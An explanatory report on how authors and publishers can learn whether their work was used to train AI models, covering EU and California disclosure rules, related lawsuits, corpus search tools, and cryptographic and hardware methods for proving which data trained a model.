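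The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train it, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the summary's form. The level of detail depends on where the data came from.

| Kind of data | What the developer must publish | What an author can learn from it |
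|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each one larger than 3% of all the public data used for that medium | Which large datasets to download and search |
| Pages from the developer's own crawling | The top 10% of domains by amount of content | That the developer used something from a listed site |
| Licensed data | Whether it has any licences, and for which media | Almost nothing |
| Other private datasets | Names, if they are already publicly known, and otherwise a general description | Sometimes the name of a collection |
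| Synthetic data | The models that generated it | Which model wrote the text, but not what it worked from |

The 3% threshold can leave large datasets unnamed. A developer that used 10 trillion tokens of public text would have to name only datasets larger than 300 billion tokens. Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, would come to about 20 billion tokens at 100,000 tokens per book. That is 0.2% of the total, so a general description would be enough.

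The list of domains is also incomplete, because it covers only pages that the developer or a contractor crawled. A developer that downloaded Common Crawl instead would name it as a public dataset and list no domains.

The synthetic data section is the most useful for checking claims about distillation, because a developer that deliberately trained on a rival's outputs has to name the rival's model. But it doesn't cover a rival's outputs that were collected by accident from web pages. It also leaves out the use of AI "to clean or enrich data". The Commission's example is generated metadata, but a developer could argue that rewriting a messy web page in clear prose is cleaning too.

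The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can check whether a developer filled in the template correctly, but according to the notice, it won't check whether the developer used any specific work. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the EU market before August 2025.

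### What the published summaries reveal

OpenAI's California summary groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the summary also gives the start of collection as around 2018. xAI's summary uses similarly broad groups. A novelist can't tell from either summary whether a particular book was used. Orr calls the early disclosures "broad and vague at best". Anthropic's is more structured, according to Goodwin (2026).

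The statute may not require much more. In an article, the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup asks whether a simple list of sources that doesn't show who supplied which dataset would satisfy it. A developer that bought several collections through one data broker might disclose only the broker's name.

The EU's public summaries of training content could be better. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, scored five documents against 242 criteria. In January 2026 they found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, so most of the five came from smaller developers. The fifth, for Microsoft's Phi-4, resembled the EU template but was not presented as the official summary.

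Hugging Face's summary for SmolLM3, a small open model, scored 96% for its account of public datasets. SmolLM3's pre-training data includes FineWeb-Edu, the public corpus that Yoneda and colleagues indexed for searching, so an author could find out in minutes whether it contains a sentence from an article. The summary is less helpful for rewritten text. Hugging Face omitted the field for models on the market that generated synthetic data and put the information in the next field. Even a perfect entry would name only the generating model, so the author would still need to search the synthetic dataset for paraphrases.

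Microsoft's document got the lowest grades, a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. When asked whether it had used public data for training, Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which doesn't help outsiders find a work in the training data in any form.

However, high grades don't always mean an author can learn much. Bria AI scored 100% for its account of private data because it says it trained its model only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little information. The researchers graded how well developers filled in the template and did not compare the answers with the training data, so a developer that left out a pirated collection could still get an A.

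### xAI's challenge to the California law

xAI, the maker of Grok, sued California in December 2025 over what it called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argues that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, takes its trade secrets and is too vague.

On March 4, 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. Popular AI reports that he treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech, which the government can regulate more easily, and found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so a ruling for either side would leave the constitutional questions open.

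California defends AB 2013 partly by arguing that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a trade secret it would have to publish. If the court upholds the law on that reasoning, the state will find it harder to require more detailed summaries later. A group of AI researchers told the court that undisclosed data can conceal benchmark contamination, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). They are right, but the law's twelve topics don't include benchmarks, so a developer could comply fully and still conceal contamination.

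### Asking about a single work

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), copyright holders can learn whether a developer used their work only by filing a lawsuit. The June 30 version of AB 412, in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026), would have given them another way by letting the owner of a registered work send the developer the work's registration number. The developer would then have had 30 days to search its datasets for "exact or substantially similar copies" and report what it found. Each day of delay after that would have been a separate violation, making the developer liable for at least $1,000, but it could have avoided a lawsuit by fixing the violation within 30 days of a warning.

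The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (Techdirt, 2026) that the bill is practically impossible to comply with. It said that the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of copyrighted works to check a corpus against, and that owners can register some works, such as private software code, without showing them to the public.

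The first point is strong against a duty to list every protected work in a corpus, but much weaker against the June version, which required a search only when an owner asked. The second point still applies, because under the bill owners did not have to send a copy in a form suitable for training. A developer might therefore have received a registration number for a text it couldn't obtain, and had nothing to search with.

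It isn't clear whether the bill required the search to find paraphrases. It required methods that could withstand "minor variations", and its examples included cropping and excerpting. A full paraphrase is hardly a minor variation, but courts sometimes find one "substantially similar" to its source. The bill suggested approximate fingerprints, and if these worked like MinHash, they would miss a full paraphrase. A developer that searched by meaning instead would get many false matches and have to decide which to report. Opponents complained that the bill punished anyone who failed to provide a "perfect list", and no current method could produce one for reworded text.

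The Senate's appropriations committee held AB 412 on August 13, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*. The two-year session ended on August 31, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that California adopted a framework for independent AI auditors through AB 1405 and SB 813. These auditors could in principle do the search that AB 412 left to the developer.

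*AI's Black Box Has Entered the Chain of Title* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a voluntary code that Japan published on August 25, 2026. Under the code, developers publish an overview of their training data or explain why they won't. A rights holder preparing legal action can name the web address where a work appeared and ask whether the developer trained on material from that address.

Asking whether a developer collected a page from a particular address can help trace reworded text. A developer that kept the source address with each rewritten page, as Cosmopedia's records do, could answer without searching for paraphrases. But if it had collected the article from a syndication partner's site, it could truthfully say that it hadn't taken it from the publisher's address. The code isn't binding, and Brinsa points out that the developers with the cleanest records have the most reason to sign up.

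The UK has no disclosure duty yet. Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* asked for one and collected more than 10,000 signatures. The government replied on August 27, 2026, that it was reviewing best practice on transparency and had not decided whether to legislate.

A bill introduced in the French Senate in December 2025 would presume that an AI system had used a protected work if any indication from the system's development, deployment or output made this plausible. The developer would then have to prove otherwise. This would help authors who have good evidence but no access to the corpus. It would also leave developers to disprove false positives. Membership tests often flag an article when the model trained on something similar, and a judge might accept that result as enough for the presumption. To rebut it, the developer would have to show that its corpus contained no version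 of the article, including reworded ones, and its own search couldn't completely rule those out.

### Searching the corpus in a lawsuit

The ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* relied on records and admissions showing that Anthropic had downloaded over seven million books from pirate sites and later bought and scanned millions of print copies, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The judge ruled that fair use did not cover keeping the pirated copies, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion.

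The expected payment was around $3,000 for each eligible work. Lawyers could check whether a book was eligible by matching titles in the downloaded collections against copyright registrations. Nobody had to show that Claude had learned from the book, and the committee notes that Anthropic did not use every copy for training. The settlement therefore shows how much download records can prove, but it didn't establish which books were in the training corpus. In spring 2026, after many authors had opted out, the court was still asking for more information about the settlement's terms.

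Other plaintiffs have searched training data directly. In a suit by authors including Sarah Silverman, OpenAI agreed in September 2024 to let the authors' representatives inspect data on a computer without internet access in a secured room. The representatives had to sign a confidentiality agreement and leave recording devices outside, and they could take notes but not copy the data. In the *New York Times* suit, OpenAI provided two virtual machines on which the newspapers' lawyers and experts searched for their own articles. They had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased some of their results in November 2024. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the folder structure and file names, so the newspapers couldn't use it to show where their articles had been used.

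These limits matter more for reworded text. A search for an exact headline can run on an ordinary computer, but a paraphrase search needs an embedding of every passage in the corpus, and plaintiffs would have to negotiate for the computing power to make them. Plaintiffs also need to search the right files, since a developer may have rewritten its source pages and deleted the originals, leaving only the rewritten versions in the final corpus. In 2022, before the authors sued, OpenAI deleted two collections of books, known as books1 and books2, that it had used for earlier models. For deleted data, plaintiffs have to rely on emails, code and testimony.

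The best example of a court finding restructured reuse is *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross wanted to build a rival to Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service, but Thomson Reuters refused it a licence. Ross then bought thousands of legal memos from a contractor. The contractor's lawyers had written the questions and answers in them using Westlaw's headnotes (short summaries of points of law), though the contractor had told them not to copy the headnotes directly.

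A memo question could resemble a headnote because both described the same court opinion, so Judge Stephanos Bibas compared all three texts. He found copying where the question closely followed the headnote's wording but the opinion's wording was different, and ruled for Thomson Reuters on 2,243 headnotes. The opinion served as a control for this shared source, much as an auditor testing a model has to rule out summaries and reprints. The comparison worked because the court had the training material and knew who had written it and from what. It relied on wording, so it would have missed a memo that made a headnote's point in entirely different words. The Third Circuit heard Ross's appeal in June 2026, the committee reports.

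### Searching a corpus that anyone can download

When a developer publishes its corpus, outsiders can search it without a lawsuit. Infini-gram, a search engine that Jiacheng Liu and colleagues released in 2024, can count how often any phrase occurs in trillions of tokens, usually within a fraction of a second. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so all the places where "a winch had jammed" occurs are next to each other in the list. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the program needs about 41 comparisons to find the first of them and another 41 to find the last. The count is the number of entries from the first to the last.

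OLMoTrace, which AI2 released in 2025, builds on infini-gram. It takes an answer from an OLMo model and finds the longest stretches that also occur word for word in the training data. It keeps those made of the least common words, because a phrase like "on the other hand" doesn't help identify where an answer came from. It then shows the documents that contain the remaining stretches. This takes a few seconds for a corpus of about 4.6 trillion tokens.

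A match shows that the text was in the corpus, which is much better evidence than a membership score. However, the model may have learned to write the sentence from another part of the corpus. If a search for several distinctive sentences finds no matches, that is good evidence against verbatim reuse, as long as the auditor allows for differences in punctuation and formatting.

Neither tool finds paraphrases, and Yoneda and colleagues' softer search finds only light rewording. Still, outsiders can run better searches on open data as methods improve, without asking permission.

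Even an open corpus requires some trust, since a developer could publish one set of files and train on another. Outsiders can check for this by repeating part of the training run, but only if the developer also publishes its training code and saved checkpoints, as AI2 does.

### Proving that a corpus produced a model

A developer that won't publish its corpus can still commit to it by publishing a cryptographic hash of the files, such as a 256-bit SHA-256 code. Changing a single comma changes the code completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code. At a gigabyte per second, one processor core could hash ten trillion tokens, which take up about 40 terabytes, in about 11 hours.

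A developer would probably hash each document into a short code, then hash the codes in pairs, and repeat this until one code remained. This structure, a Merkle tree, lets the developer prove that one document is in the corpus without revealing the others. For 10 billion documents, the proof is 34 codes, about one kilobyte. If the developer sorts the documents by code before building the tree, it can also prove that a file is absent by showing the two neighbouring entries that the file's code would fall between.

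The commitment alone doesn't show that the developer trained on these files. Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a way to check this in 2023, which they call proof of training data. It works roughly as follows:

1. The developer commits to the data, the code and a series of checkpoints. The starting weights must come from a known random procedure. Otherwise, it could train secretly on pirated books and present the result as its starting point.
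2. The verifier, who has access to all these materials, picks some of the segments between checkpoints and retrains them.
3. If the retrained weights don't closely match the next checkpoint, the developer's account is wrong.
4. The verifier also runs cheaper checks on the other segments. A model temporarily predicts the data it has just trained on unusually well, so a checkpoint should have lower loss on the latest segment than on data that comes later.

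Suppose the run has 100 segments and the verifier retrains five, which takes about 5% of the original computation. If the developer changed the data in 20 segments, the verifier has about a 68% chance of retraining at least one changed segment. If the developer changed only one, the chance is 5%. The checks that need less computation help detect large substitutions, but probably not one extra novel among trillions of tokens. Graphics chips also differ slightly in their numerical results, so the verifier has to accept a near match, and one novel might change the weights by less than the tolerance.

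Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh removed that tolerance in 2024. In their method, the developer computes at higher precision than it needs, rounds the results, and records how it rounded the borderline cases. An auditor with a different type of chip can follow the record and get exactly the same weights, so one undeclared book would change the final hash. The auditor has to repeat the entire run, but a referee can settle a dispute by recomputing only the first step at which the two sides differ. They find that step by comparing checkpoints, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million steps.

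Both methods require the verifier to see the data, but a zero-knowledge proof could let the developer keep it private. The proof is a mathematical certificate that a computation was done correctly, and it reveals nothing about the computation's secret inputs. A developer could use one to prove that training on the files behind a published hash produced its model.

Secure hardware is another way to keep the data private. Some processors, including Nvidia's recent data-centre chips, can run a program in a protected mode and sign a statement identifying the program. The statement could include the hash of the data.

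| Method | Tested on | Cost in the test | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining some segments | GPT-2, about 120 million parameters | A small share of the training run | That the developer did not add data to segments that nobody retrained |
| Exact repetition | GPT-2 and an image classifier of 23 million parameters | The whole training run again | An auditor who sees all the data |
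| Zero-knowledge proof (Kaizen, 2024) | An image classifier of 10 million parameters | About 15 minutes of proving for each training step on 16 images | The cryptography |
| Secure hardware | Answering prompts, with models of up to 70 billion parameters | Usually under 7% | The chip maker and the physical security of the machines |

At Kaizen's speed, proving 100,000 training steps one after another would take almost three years, for a model thousands of times smaller than a commercial chatbot. Checking the proof takes a fraction of a second. Proofs may well get faster, but they are now far too slow for commercial chatbots.

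Secure hardware is much closer to practical use, although the figure in the table comes from running models, not training them. Training across thousands of connected chips would probably slow down more, because the chips have to encrypt what they send one another. The larger worry is that the developer, whom the verifier doesn't trust, usually controls the machines. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which showed that someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract signing keys from protected server processors. A developer with those keys could sign false statements.

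### Tracing the committed files to their sources

Even a perfect proof of this kind shows only which files the developer used. Suppose a newspaper asks about its ferry story, and the corpus contains only the paraphrase with the stuck winch. The developer could validly prove that the newspaper's file is absent. The commitment binds the developer to the paraphrase but doesn't show where that text came from.

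So somebody still has to search the committed files for paraphrases, and such searches make errors. With secure hardware, the newspaper's expert could submit a search program, the developer could run it on the committed corpus inside the protected machine, and the machine would output only the matching passages. This would keep the rest of the corpus private and prevent the developer from substituting a cleaner one. An expert would then have to judge whether the matches came from the newspaper's story, from another site's report of the same delay, or from the ferry company's press release.

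A developer could answer that question better if it also committed to its raw downloads and recorded every rewriting step. Each record would contain the prompt, the rewriting model, and hashes of the source page and the rewritten passage. If the rewriting is reproducible, an auditor could rerun it for a few thousand randomly chosen records and check that the hashes match. The newspaper's expert would then have to search only the raw pages, where the story would still be in its original words.

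This works only if the developer did the rewriting itself. If it bought finished question-and-answer pairs from a vendor, its records would begin when the pairs were delivered, and the auditor would also need the vendor's records.
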